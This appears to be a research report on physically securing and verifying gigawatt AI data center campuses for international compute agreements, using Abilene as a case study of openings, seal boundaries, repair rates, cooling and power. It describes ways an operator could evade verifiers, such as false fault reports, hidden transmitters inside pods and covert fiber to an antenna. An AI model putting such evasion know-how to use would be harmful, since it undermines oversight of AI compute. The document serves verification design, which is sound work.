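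The single-facility rule could seriously constrain very large training runs. Two enclaves at different sites can't have a direct network connection, so people have to carry any transfer above the limit between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might train separately and synchronize this way once a day, but they call the idea speculative and say that training across several sites may be infeasible. The effect on a campus depends largely on what counts as one facility. Protected conduits can join eight neighboring buildings if they count as one facility. If each building counts separately, a company would have to fit its largest training run in one building or find a new way to train.

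The draft concentrates on things that take years to plan, such as construction and hardware purchases. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. A company could meet the six-month target only if it already had suitable buildings, because nobody can add continuous shielding and new entrances to a working data hall in that time. The experience at Y-12 supports this.

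Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that the existing rules are sufficient, writing that SL5 "may generally warrant an updated version of ICD 705", with possible additions for AI data centers. That seems right, since much of the SCIF rulebook is about offices. It covers soundproofing, safes and the angle of computer screens, while a data hall has few conversations to overhear and much more heat to remove. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) likewise treats data centers for the most advanced models as a distinct class of infrastructure. Thiergart and colleagues leave several questions open, including how strong the rack shielding must be, whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how to separate power and cooling that several Red Zones share.

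### Can an outsider check a secure site?

Utah, Y-12 and Pantex are good evidence that a determined owner can secure a large campus, despite lapses like the one in 2012. They are much weaker evidence that a rival could verify one. The NSA's building has to satisfy an American accrediting official, and the Department of Energy inspects its own plants. The SL5 draft goes further by having the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the facility. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance, but it clearly would not for a rival state.

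Some SCIF rules would make verification harder. Site managers have to protect the construction plans, which a verifier would want to use to find every penetration. Foreign officers work in some American SCIFs, and the 2021 specifications have a chapter on their offices, but these officers come from the United States' closest intelligence partners.

The rules for SCIFs outside the United States give a better idea of what a distrustful party would ask for, because there the Americans have reason to suspect the builders. In countries where the threat is high, specially trained technicians watch uncleared workers from the start of construction, including during work on public areas next to the SCIF. Americans with top secret clearances close up the walls and do the finishing. If the SCIF later expands into space that was not adequately controlled, the builders must first strip that space out,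 which the National Counterintelligence and Security Center calls "maximum demolition".

A verifier who arrived at a finished AI campus would have the same reason to distrust its walls but could hardly ask the operator to demolish them. It might reasonably ask to have its own people present while the operator built the next campus. This would be easier to agree on before construction began, and it would help only with new campuses.

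Outsiders have checked a small part of one of these sites. In 1994 the United States invited the IAEA to inspect about 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at Y-12 that it no longer needed for weapons. The inspectors could measure and seal the containers in a single storage vault, and the rest of the plant stayed closed to them. That arrangement could work for a store of spare AI chips, but not for a running data hall, which can't stay shut like a vault.

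## What makes up a gigawatt AI campus, and how many ways lead in?

OpenAI uses a campus in Abilene, Texas, that covers about 875 acres, slightly more than Y-12, and has eight nearly identical buildings. Sealing them would first require knowing how many openings each one has. State filings and trade reports give the buildings' main dimensions, which allow a rough estimate of that number with some engineering assumptions.

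### Abilene in November 2026

Crusoe, an energy and data center company, began building at Abilene in June 2024. Oracle owns the chips. The research group Epoch AI tracks the site through satellite images, filings and company statements. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings were running by 1 November 2026. Their combined IT power (electricity for the computers and network equipment) was 824 megawatts.

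The evidence is good for six of the eight buildings. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI assumed the last two would take as long to finish as Building 3 had from a similar stage. The Building 7 entry in the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a planned completion date of 21 December 2026, so the last buildings may still be unfinished.

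Crusoe describes the campus as a 1.2-gigawatt project, and the difference between that figure and 824 megawatts is mostly cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares six sources that put the total power of one building between 139 and 190 megawatts, and uses 147. Eight buildings at 147 megawatts need just under 1.2 gigawatts.

Sources also disagree about the size of the buildings. Crusoe (2025) announced a first phase of "two buildings at 980,000 square feet," which is their combined size, though some accounts take it as the size of each. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists a shell of 484,960 square feet for Building 2, and the department has the same figure on file for Building 1. Two such shells total about 970,000 square feet and eight total about 3.9 million, which fits Crusoe's total of roughly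 4 million. If each building had 980,000 square feet, the campus would have nearly 8 million.

### Inside one building

Each building is one story tall. According to ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*, four data halls of 106,000 square feet each open off a central utility hall. That gives each building about 424,000 square feet of data hall, more than four times the computer space the NSA planned for its whole Utah site.

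A hall can hold 500 racks and supply them with 25 megawatts. Crusoe designed each building for up to 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At 72 chips to a rack, that many would fill about 700 of the building's 2,000 rack positions. The others presumably hold network, storage and cooling equipment or stay empty.

The contractors repeated the same design wherever they could. The project lead at DPR Construction told ENR that someone who walks 20 steps into a hall has seen all of it. The first two buildings used only four types of wall panel. This repetition would help an inspector, because one set of verified drawings could serve several buildings and an extra door or pipe would stand out.

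The same approach produced a thin shell. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation describes Building 3 as a steel frame with insulated metal panels and some glass curtain wall. The glass would fit poorly with both the SCIF rules and the SL5 draft.

### Outside the data halls

Rows of chillers, each with 24 fans on top, stand outside the buildings. They continuously remove heat from water that circulates through the building in a closed loop, and almost none of the water leaves. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) reports that the first fill takes a million gallons per building and that maintenance then uses about 12,600 gallons a year.

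Two substations bring in power from the grid. The older one supplies 200 megawatts. The newer one covers 12.5 acres and supplies a gigawatt, all of which was live by 10 March 2026, according to *Abilene Data Center Development* by Mortenson, the contractor. Three of the newer substation's five main transformers were temporary units that Mortenson expected to replace by October, so crews were still moving some of the campus's heaviest equipment months after the first buildings had opened.

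The campus also has a gas power plant with ten turbines. The state's air permit file, which includes *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025), lists their capacity as 360.5 megawatts, and the permit allows them to run every hour of the year. Crusoe told Floodlight, a news organization, that it would use them only for backup, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported in April that the campus was using both turbine and grid power. The permit also covers up to 62 diesel generators.

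A draft plan of the power plant in the same file gives an idea of what crosses a site like this. It shows a fence, vehicle gates, two fiber-optic feeds and separate power lines to Buildings 1 and 2. It also shows underground pipes for natural gas, diesel, ammonia, drinking water, firewater and sewage. Building 7 has its own guard house, fire pump building and outdoor enclosures for mechanical and electrical equipment.

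### Other campuses

Vantage, a data center developer, is building a campus called Frontier in the next county. Construction Owners' *Vantage Breaks Ground on 1.4GW Texas Data Center Campus* (2025) describes ten single-story buildings totaling 3.7 million square feet on 1,200 acres. Like Abilene, Frontier will cool its chips with a closed loop, but its power will come from gas turbines on site. Each building will have three meet-me rooms, 30 across the campus, where outside telecom companies connect their cables to the building's network.

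Microsoft has taken over two more buildings that Crusoe is constructing beside OpenAI's eight at Abilene, so Bernstein (2026) counts ten in *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration*. Epoch AI expects the two new buildings to open in late 2027 (*Crusoe Abilene Expansion*). Crusoe (2026) says that each will supply 336 megawatts of IT power and that the pair will have a 900-megawatt power plant. The *Lancium* entry in Baxtel's industry database lists each building at about 738,000 square feet. The last column of the table divides 1,000 megawatts by the IT power of one building.

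| Campus | Buildings | Square feet per building | IT power per building (MW) | Buildings per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene (OpenAI) | 8 | 485,000 | 103 | 9.7 |
| Frontier (planned) | 10 | 370,000 | 140 | 7.1 |
| Abilene (Microsoft, planned) | 2 | 738,000 | 336 | 3.0 |

Newer chips draw more power per rack, so a campus can use more power without adding buildings. A verifier who planned for eight buildings per campus could soon face two or three larger ones.

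Campuses vary even more in land area than in their buildings. Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, has one main building of 785,000 square feet. Epoch AI measured the whole site, including substations, at about 96 acres (0.39 square kilometers). Meta's planned Hyperion campus in Louisiana covers about 2,700 acres. Livio and colleagues rank only Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Tennessee, above Abilene in computing capacity.

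### Counting the openings

The estimate below is for one Abilene building. The building's dimensions and power figures come from the filings, ENR and Epoch AI. The other inputs are assumptions, which someone with the construction drawings could replace with real counts in an afternoon.

**Doors and hatches.** A building of 485,000 square feet that is twice as long as it is wide has about 3,000 feet of outer wall, or closer to 4,000 if the four halls are separate wings. Building codes generally require at least two exits from a large room and limit how far anyone has to walk to reach one. An exit every 100 to 200 feet gives 15 to 40 emergency exits. The estimate also includes two to six staff entrances, plus one or two loading doors and one or two roof hatches for each hall.

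**Air vents.** The cooling loop removes the heat, but the people inside need fresh air and battery rooms need exhaust fans. The estimate assumes 5 to 15 vents per hall.

**Coolant pipes.** The heat to be removed sets the amount of water:

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × temperature rise)

Removing 103 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes a flow of about 2.5 cubic meters per second. At a speed of 2.5 meters per second, that flow needs pipes with a total cross-section of one square meter in each direction, which means four pipes 60 centimeters wide or 14 pipes 30 centimeters wide. Counting both directions, 8 to 28 pipes pass through the wall. This assumes that the builders join the chillers' pipes into large mains outside the wall. If each chiller removes one or two megawatts, the building needs roughly 50 to 100 chillers, and separate pipes for each would mean 100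 to 200 openings.

**Power cables.** The current depends on the voltage at which electricity enters. The power plant drawing shows a 34.5-kilovolt feed. At that voltage, 103 megawatts is about 1,700 amps. Four cable circuits could carry that, and a full set of spares would make eight. If transformers outside the wall reduce the voltage to 480 volts, the current rises to about 124,000 amps, which takes about 310 conduits (protective tubes for cables) at 400 amps each. The outdoor electrical enclosures at Building 7 suggest the real number is nearer the high end. ENR also describes prefabricated racks of underground conduit, so many of these cables probably come up through the floor.

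**Fiber, controls and drains.** Each of the power plant's two fiber feeds has three four-inch conduits. For a data building, the estimate assumes two or three entry points with 3 to 12 conduits each. It adds 10 to 50 conduits for wiring to the building's chillers, generators, cameras and alarms. Water mains, fire mains, sewers and drains add 10 to 60 pipes, depending mainly on whether rainwater from the roof runs down inside the building.

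| Opening | One building | Eight buildings | Grows mainly with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff entrances | 2–6 | 16–48 | number of buildings |
| Emergency exits | 15–40 | 120–320 | wall length |
| Loading doors | 4–8 | 32–64 | number of halls |
| Roof hatches | 4–8 | 32–64 | number of halls |
| Air vents | 20–60 | 160–480 | floor area |
| Coolant pipes | 8–28 | 64–224 | power |
| Power cables or conduits | 8–310 | 64–2,480 | power and voltage |
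| Fiber conduits | 6–36 | 48–288 | number of buildings |
| Control and alarm conduits | 10–50 | 80–400 | power |
| Water, sewers and drains | 10–60 | 80–480 | floor area |
| **Total** | **about 90–600** | **about 700–4,850** | |

A person could walk or climb through only about 25 to 60 of the openings in one building, or 200 to 500 across the campus. The rest matter mainly for controlling data. Among these, the fiber conduits may matter out of proportion to their number, because a single four-inch conduit can hold cables with thousands of fibers.

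The range is wide mainly because of the transformers. Low-voltage power conduits make up about half of the high total for one building, and a designer could avoid nearly all of them by bringing power in at 34.5 kilovolts. The operator of an existing building could not easily make that change.

Even the high total is not unreasonable by nuclear standards. If inspectors put one seal on every opening and checked each seal once a year, the campus would need between 3 and 20 percent as many checks as the IAEA made worldwide in 2025. That is a heavy load for one site, but an inspectorate could hire enough staff to handle it. However, the comparison makes the campus look easier to seal than it is, because a nuclear seal usually goes on something that stays shut, and many of these openings can't stay shut.

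### Walls, roofs and floors

The count leaves out the shell of each building. The first two buildings have 672 wall panels each, and ENR reports that crews put up 15 to 20 a day. A crew with the right tools could presumably take one down and put it back in a few hours. If each later building has as many, the campus has about 5,400 panels, more than the highest estimate for all the other openings combined. The metal seals that inspectors use on casks would be of little use here unless they could also show that nobody had unfastened a panel.

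Most of the building's surface is roof and floor. If the walls are 35 feet high, they cover about 105,000 square feet, while the roof and the floor cover 485,000 each. An inspector who walked around the outside would see about a tenth of the surface. The floor is the hardest part to check because the 11-acre concrete slab hides the conduits that pass under it and can't be lifted for inspection.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better can show data halls, substations, generators and site entrances, although seeing the fans on air-cooled chillers usually requires better than 30 centimeters. A verifier could therefore use satellite images to count the chillers and notice new ones, but not to count the conduits.

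### What happens as a campus grows

Some of these numbers grow more slowly than floor area. A building with twice the floor area and the same shape has only about 1.4 times as much wall, so it needs about 1.4 times as many emergency exits if their spacing stays the same. Using fewer, larger buildings also reduces the number of exits. Microsoft's two buildings will supply 672 megawatts, while OpenAI's design would need six or seven buildings to supply as much. On the assumptions above, the two larger buildings would have roughly 60 percent fewer emergency exits than the six or seven smaller ones.

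Coolant pipes and power cables don't benefit in this way. A megawatt needs the same flow of water and the same current in a large building as in a small one. Designers can use wider pipes or higher voltages to reduce the number of openings, but the total cross-section of pipe still grows in proportion to the power.

The number of network links between buildings can grow faster than the number of buildings. Eight buildings need eight links if they all connect through one central point, but 28 if each connects directly to every other. With direct connections, a ten-building campus like Frontier would need 45. Each link passes through two walls and may carry traffic that the verifier wants to inspect.

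The outer fence grows more slowly than any of them. If the 875 acres at Abilene were square, the fence would be about 4.7 miles long. The outer walls of the eight buildings total between 4.5 and 6 miles, although the buildings cover only a tenth of the land. A verifier who moved the boundary from the fence to the building shells would have far less ground to search but about as much perimeter to watch, or more.

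## Where could the sealed boundary run, and how often would it be opened?

At Abilene, a verifier could draw the sealed boundary around the whole campus, each building, each data hall or each pod (a group of racks that works as one unit). A boundary at the campus fence would be the easiest to set up, but it would enclose thousands of people and all the computing. A pod is small enough to watch closely, but there are hundreds of them, and technicians have to open one whenever a part inside needs replacing.

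### Four possible boundaries

The campus has one fence, eight buildings and, if every building follows the same plan, 32 data halls. Nobody has published a pod count, but it can be estimated from each building's IT power, which Epoch AI puts at 103 megawatts. In AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout*, Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, says the company budgets 130 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At that rate, each building would hold about 790 racks and the campus about 6,300, or roughly 790 pods of eight racks each.

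The estimate is probably a little high, because network and storage equipment uses some of the power. Crusoe's figure of 50,000 chips per building gives about 690 pods. The number will also change with the hardware. Lochmiller expects racks that draw 600 kilowatts. A campus with Abilene's IT power would need only about 1,400 of those, or 170 pods of eight.

| Boundary | Number | Racks inside each | Who has to go in | Time to a banned training run |
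|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus fence | 1 | 6,300 | Everyone on site, including builders, drivers and power plant staff | 8 minutes |
| Building | 8 | 790 | Repair technicians, cooling and electrical staff, cleaners | 1 hour |
| Data hall | 32 | 200 | Mostly repair technicians | 4 hours |
| Pod | about 790 | 8 | Repair technicians | 4–5 days |

The last column roughly measures what a verifier would lose if it missed a breach and the chips inside that boundary worked unobserved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI's figures imply that the whole campus can do about 2 × 10²¹ calculations a second at low (8-bit) precision. The times assume that the chips run at full speed, which they never quite do, so a real run might take two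 or three times as long.

Even at that slower pace, a single pod could break the proposed limit in about two weeks, so a verifier who lost track of one until the next annual inspection could miss a serious violation. An hour out of sight during a repair is far too short for a pod to break the limit, so the risk is that someone uses the hour to install something that keeps working after the door closes.

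### Keeping chips inside the fence

Scher and Thiergart propose that both sides jointly monitor the perimeter of a data center and the gates through which goods pass. They rate the feasibility as "High", meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle, and think governments could design and set up the system in under two years. They cite the continuous monitoring rules in START, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. They assume governments as determined as the United States was after the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. Their optimism seems reasonable here because fences, gates and cameras already exist, and the new step is to share control of them.

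The arms control precedents involved much larger objects, however. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles depended on equipment that let the United States check missiles as they left a particular Soviet facility. A missile needs a truck or a railcar to move it. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would prohibit anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 of Nvidia's older H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Seven or eight of Abilene's chips would together exceed that limit and fit in a suitcase, so the people at the gates would have to search bags as well as vehicles.

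Abilene's construction schedule would have made checking at the fence harder. By Epoch AI's estimates, Building 1 was fully running in late September 2025, and Buildings 7 and 8 followed at the start of November 2026. Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two* puts the peak construction workforce at nearly 5,000. For the 13 months when the fence enclosed both working AI chips and a building site, a verifier there would have had to check construction crews who had no reason to go near a chip, while a verifier at the walls of Building 1 could have ignored most of them.

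Scher and Thiergart say that joint monitoring of network traffic may also be desirable but leave it out of that part of their analysis. Leaving it out seems right, because a fence around 875 acres does almost nothing to control where data goes. Someone inside could run a fiber from one building to another, or from a data hall to a shed with an antenna, and people watching the gates would never see it.

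### Buildings and data halls

A verifier who wants to control data has to draw the boundary at the building shell or further in. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install their own cameras inside data centers and point them mainly at the chips. The cameras could show whether anyone swaps in unauthorized chips, tampers with existing ones or changes the cables that limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data.

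Sealing a data hall has some advantages over sealing the whole building. If the cooling and electrical equipment is in the central utility hall, its maintenance staff rarely need to enter the data hall. An inspector can also examine an inside wall from both sides, which is harder with a roof or a 35-foot-high outer wall. A hall could serve as one of the Red Zones in the SL5 draft. But it shares the building's floor slab and any conduits beneath it, and technicians go in and out all day.

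Verification proposals tend not to consider the hall as a possible boundary. *Verification for International AI Governance*, for example, compares single chips, pods, shipping containers and whole data centers. One reason may be that a hall is mainly a division of the building. At Abilene it contains about 25 pods, and the boundary between one hall and the next need not match any boundary between computing jobs.

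### Why some researchers prefer pods

A pod, by contrast, often does a complete job. *Verification for International AI Governance* defines it as dozens to hundreds of chips that work together on training or on inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The operator could therefore make checkable claims about what a pod received and sent out, using a gateway machine on its connections. The chips inside exchange so much data that recording all of it would be impractical. The report also recommends a gap of at least a few feet between a pod and other hardware, so that nearby equipment can't easily pick up stray signals.

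A site can use pod gateways together with a gateway at the edge of the data center. An operator who wants to secretly send data out through the network then has to defeat at least two devices. The same report warns that this protection weakens greatly if the operator can physically access the hardware.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Cankaya, MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2026) describes a pod boundary in more detail. The design puts a sheet-metal enclosure with maintenance doors around eight Blackwell racks, and adds radio jammers, sensors and metal sheets between the racks. Cankaya accepts leaks of a few kilobits a second, because copying a model with 70 billion weights at five kilobits a second would take more than three years.

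How well this works depends on what the pod is doing. A pod running inference needs to exchange only a few gigabits a second with the outside, even when each chip produces thousands of words or word fragments a second, so the verifier can monitor the traffic cheaply. Pods that train a model together exchange far more data, and the most demanding training would need hundreds of verifier-controlled optical devices at each enclosure. Cankaya still expects these devices to cost only a few percent as much as the servers they monitor.

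Scher and Thiergart describe a cheaper way to separate pods, using cabling instead of metal. The operator would connect perhaps 128 chips with fast links and leave only slow links between groups. That is enough for inference but makes it inefficient to train a large model across many groups. Inspectors and cameras would check that nobody added cables. Scher and Thiergart also rate this as highly feasible within one or two years, but warn that better methods of training across slow connections could defeat it.

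### Less wall, more crossings

Sealing pods instead of buildings would create about 100 times as many boundaries but leave inspectors much less surface to examine. Cankaya's enclosure uses 68 square meters of panel, so 790 of them would have about 580,000 square feet of surface. The walls, roofs and floors of the eight buildings total roughly 8.6 million square feet, about 15 times as much. An inspector can also walk around an enclosure and touch it. Nobody can see the underside, so Cankaya proposes placing a plate of tempered glass under each rack that would shatter if someone drilled up through the floor.

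The drawback of sealing individual pods is the number of connections that have to cross the boundary. Cankaya assumes 64 power cables for each pod, or about 50,000 for the campus, compared with the earlier estimate of 64 to 2,480 power cables or conduits entering the eight buildings. Each pod also needs cooling pipes, airflow and fiber. Most of the verifier's work would shift from checking the shell, as with a sealed building, to checking cables and pipes. Identical pods would help, because inspectors could learn one layout and look for departures from it.

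The number of seals would still be manageable if the doors stayed shut. If each enclosure had two doors with one seal each, the enclosures would need about 1,600 seals, compared with 150 to 380 for the emergency exits and roof hatches of all eight buildings.

Cankaya's enclosures and seals are one of several layers of protection at a guarded site with cameras, motion sensors and unannounced inspections. The design came out of three weeks of research, and Cankaya recommends that the parties to an agreement build a prototype and have people attack it before relying on the design.

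### How often would technicians open the racks?

AI hardware fails often, but nobody seems to publish how often technicians have to open a rack. The closest figure is a failure rate in *ReviveMoE* (2026), which cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5 percent of hardware failed each month and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. IBM's data predate the paper. If the rate applies to eight-chip machines, Abilene's 400,000 chips are equivalent to 50,000 machines, of which 1,000 to 2,500 would fail each month, or 33 to 83 a day.

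If each of the 6,300 racks needs hands-on work once every 90 days, technicians open about 70 racks a day, which is within this range.

Other sources count failures of all kinds, which gives higher totals. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 63 machines, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, the same generation as Abilene's. At that rate per chip, a campus with 400,000 chips would have about 245 failures a day. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) collects earlier figures, including a best average of 56.6 hours between failures for a cluster of 3,000 chips, which would mean about 57 failures a day on a campus of that size.

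Technicians don't need to touch the hardware after every failure. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures were of types that operators normally clear by restarting a program, a chip or a machine. If the other seven all needed a technician, Abilene would have about 100 openings a day. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of large AI clusters, assumes that most failed servers go through automated repair first and that people step in only if that fails.

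A repair can also take more than one opening. *HardwareDx* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing faults in data centers, reports that each machine has over 100 replaceable parts and that technicians may have to try several fixes. In the cluster described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), every repaired machine has to pass a test of two to two and a half hours before it goes back to work. If the machine fails, someone presumably has to open it again.

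These estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or three, but 70 repairs a day is a reasonable working figure. That is about nine a day in each building and two in each hall. Each pod would be opened for repair about once every 11 days.

Technicians would probably open some pods far more often than others. At Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a job. Operators sometimes did this as a precaution, so the figure doesn't measure repairs directly. If repairs at Abilene were as concentrated, technicians would open the same 40 or so pods almost every day and each of the others about once every three weeks.

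### What frequent opening does to a seal

An intact seal doesn't show what a technician did while the door was legitimately open. If no trusted person watched the repair, continuity of knowledge ends there. A new seal fitted afterward can show only that the pod has stayed as the technician left it, and the technician could have left a hidden transmitter inside.

The workload is also large. Seventy openings a day is about 25,500 a year, so one new seal per opening would mean slightly more seal checks than the IAEA carried out worldwide in 2025. At the lower IBM rate, it would still be about 12,000. Inspectors would have to match dozens of broken seals a day with repair records. If one record in 100 were missing or wrong, they would have about 250 unexplained openings a year at the higher rate. Under similar conditions, guards at Y-12 stopped taking every alarm seriously.

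An operator who wanted to get into a pod could also report a false fault. The operator runs the software that detects failures and can pull a machine out of service for seeming slow, a problem that leaves little physical evidence of whether it was real. Repeated visits to the same pod wouldn't look suspicious either, since a few bad machines normally cause much of the trouble.

Frequent replacement helps slightly because it gives an adversary less time to work on any particular seal. White and colleagues raised the time available to an adversary as a concern about long-lived seals. The benefit matters little if the adversary can wait and enter during the next repair.

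With electronic seals, the verifier could compare seal logs with repair records remotely. But it would need to see the work to find out what happened while a door was open. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that replacing or adjusting hardware in a pod puts verification at risk unless the verifier has an inspector present. It calls for research on how much of operators' time this would take.

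Operators would have strong reasons to resist waiting for an inspector at each repair. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that one AI cluster cut the average time to return a faulty machine to service from about 56 hours to 5 within six months. The main remaining delay was the schedule of the outside company that maintained the chips, and operators would have to wait on the inspector's schedule as well.

### When cameras and guards do better

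Cameras suit pod doors better than they suit most busy places, because a hall with about 25 pods and two repairs a day is fairly quiet. The doors would be closed almost all the time, and inspectors could review footage of every opening. The footage could also show whether as many parts went in as came out, much as instruments at a CANDU reactor count fuel bundles.

A camera can't show whether a replacement circuit board is genuine. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* lets customers replace some parts, including power supplies, and tells them to use only replacements that Nvidia provides. A verifier could build on this by checking a stock of spare parts in advance and sealing the storeroom, which would stay shut for longer than a pod. Cameras would then follow each part from the storeroom to the rack. The method gets harder as the variety of parts grows, and each machine has over 100 replaceable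 parts, so the storeroom would be large.

Staff entrances and loading doors are too busy for seals, and probably for cameras alone. Guards can search bags and stop people who have no reason to be there, but they would have to answer at least partly to the verifier. Scher and colleagues go further in their draft agreement, which at first gives inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. They hope that tamper-resistant controls built into chips will later allow fewer inspections.

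Ordinary seals remain the best choice for emergency exits, roof hatches and storerooms. If a door is opened only twice a year, a broken seal is a clear signal, and nobody has to watch the door the rest of the time.

### Opening pods less often

The operator could also repair pods on a schedule. If it left failed machines in place and opened each pod once every 90 days, the campus would have about nine openings a day instead of 70. Inspectors could plan to attend, and the operator could no longer use a breakdown as an excuse to open a pod on a day it chose.

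The drawback is that, at IBM's rates, 6 to 15 percent of the machines in a pod would be out of service by the end of 90 days. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui and Ranjan, 2025) uses two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer to project that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to handle chip failures. The ranges are similar, but it isn't clear that the same spares could cover both needs, because the projected spare capacity would be needed even if technicians repaired machines promptly. According to *AIReSim*, a job stalls if the spares run out.

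*Verification for International AI Governance* takes the idea further, in a proposal it calls highly speculative, for military users who want to keep the location of their chips secret. Both sides would inspect one or more pods inside a standard shipping container at a shared facility. The owner could then move the container anywhere, as long as it kept sending proof that nobody had tampered with it. If the proof stopped for longer than an agreed time, the container would have to come back for inspection. A failed part would stay broken unless the container came back. Abilene's location is public, so most of the benefit would disappear there, although the operator could still have pods inspected and sealed before they arrived.

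RAND's 2026 design avoids openings by building the whole site around security. Its inference centers strictly partition the system and use one-way data links, and RAND says they could be built now with proven technology. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a similar design with fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and minimal staff on site. That center would also have to tolerate delays and work only intermittently.

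Those choices remove many of the reasons to open a door, but they also rule out much of what a commercial campus does. RAND says limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An operator might be able to run a small part of a campus this way. A verifier would still need its own seals or cameras to check the owner.

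Comer and Young are skeptical of the alternative of adding controls to a general-purpose data center, saying it "has limited upside". They were discussing protection against theft, but a verifier at an existing campus like Abilene would have to take this approach.

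## How can cooling and power cross a sealed boundary?

An operator can keep a data hall's door shut for days, but water and electricity must flow through its walls constantly. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so an Abilene building that feeds 103 megawatts to its computers must remove about 103 megawatts of heat. The chillers, pumps and transformers need regular service, mostly from people who have no reason to go near a chip.

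Designers of secure buildings try to keep such equipment out. *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), the US Department of Defense's design criteria for SCIFs and similar spaces, recommends leaving utilities and general support spaces outside the secure area. It also treats every duct, pipe and conduit that enters as a vulnerability the designer has to address.

### From the chip to the outdoor air

Each Blackwell chip sits under a cold plate, a hollow metal block with liquid flowing through it. The liquid carries the heat out of the rack to a heat exchanger, where it flows along one side of thin metal plates while water from the building's own loop flows along the other. Heat passes through the plates, but the liquids never mix. Pumps send the building's water through the wall to the chillers, where fans blow outdoor air across coils to remove the heat, and the cooled water comes back.

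Where the chillers stand outdoors, as at Abilene, the water in the building's closed cooling loop crosses the wall twice on every circuit. Grizzel (2026) writes in *Closed-loop cooling in Oracle AI data centers*, "The heat leaves the building; cooling liquid does not," but for such sites that is right only in the sense that the system uses up almost no water.

A verifier could ask the operator to put a heat exchanger at the sealed boundary. The liquid that reaches the racks would stay inside, and the building loop, chillers and main pumps would be outside. Cooling staff could sample the water and overhaul the chillers without entering the hall. Crusoe expects this maintenance to use very little water, which staff could replace from outside.

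The exchanger would be part of the wall, so the verifier would have to examine it. Technicians seldom need to open one, so it is a good place for a seal. Heat only flows through the plates if one side is a few degrees cooler than the other, so the chillers would have to make slightly colder water, which is less efficient.

This arrangement depends on liquid cooling, because air carries so little heat that it would need enormous openings:

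volume per second = heat ÷ (heat capacity per cubic meter × temperature rise)

Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature. Removing 103 megawatts with air that warms by 10°C would take about 8,600 cubic meters of air per second. At five meters per second, that flow would require 1,700 square meters of opening in each direction, compared with about one square meter of pipe cross-section for water. The air intakes and outlets together would take up about a third of the building's outer wall.

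Liquid cooling doesn't reach every component, however. NLR's *Data Center Cooling System* describes a data center at a US national laboratory where equipment without liquid cooling releases its heat into the air, which walls of fans then cool. If the fans blow the air over water-cooled coils inside the hall, this heat also leaves by pipe, and the hall needs only enough fresh air for the people in it.

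A pod enclosure is harder to cool this way. If 15 percent of the heat from an eight-rack pod goes into the air, removing it would take about 13 cubic meters of air a second and about 2.6 square meters of opening in each direction. A water-cooled coil inside the enclosure would avoid most of that, but it would be one more machine to service behind a sealed door.

### From the grid to the rack

Power reaches Abilene's two substations at 138,000 and 345,000 volts. Transformers there reduce the voltage, and smaller ones near the buildings reduce it again to a few hundred volts. Distribution units then divide the power among the racks. Batteries, generators and the gas turbines provide backup.

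The substations, turbines and generators can stay outside any boundary drawn at a building or closer in. Mortenson built the substations and worked on the transmission connection with AEP, the local utility, so outside crews need access to at least some of this equipment, and may need it at any hour, such as after a storm. If the sealed boundary ran along the campus fence, a verifier would have to check those crews and their trucks at the gate. The larger substation has a spare transformer in service, so crews can usually shift the load and replace another transformer without blacking out the campus.

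The transformers that serve a hall could sit inside or outside its sealed boundary. One cable circuit could supply a 25-megawatt hall at 34,500 volts, but at 480 volts the hall would need about 75 conduits. Putting the transformers inside would remove most of those openings, but it would also bring in heavy equipment, a fire risk and electricians to maintain them. Leaving them outside seems better if the conduits all enter in one place, because inspectors can examine fixed conduits far more easily than they can follow electricians around.

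SCIF rules favor the same approach, since they call for power to enter at a single point. The 2020 specifications from ODNI, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, also let builders leave empty conduits for later expansion only if they fill and cap them. Abilene may have few empty conduits. Rosendin's superintendent told ENR that data center owners often ask for spare capacity that goes unused, and that his team built to code requirements and industry standards instead.

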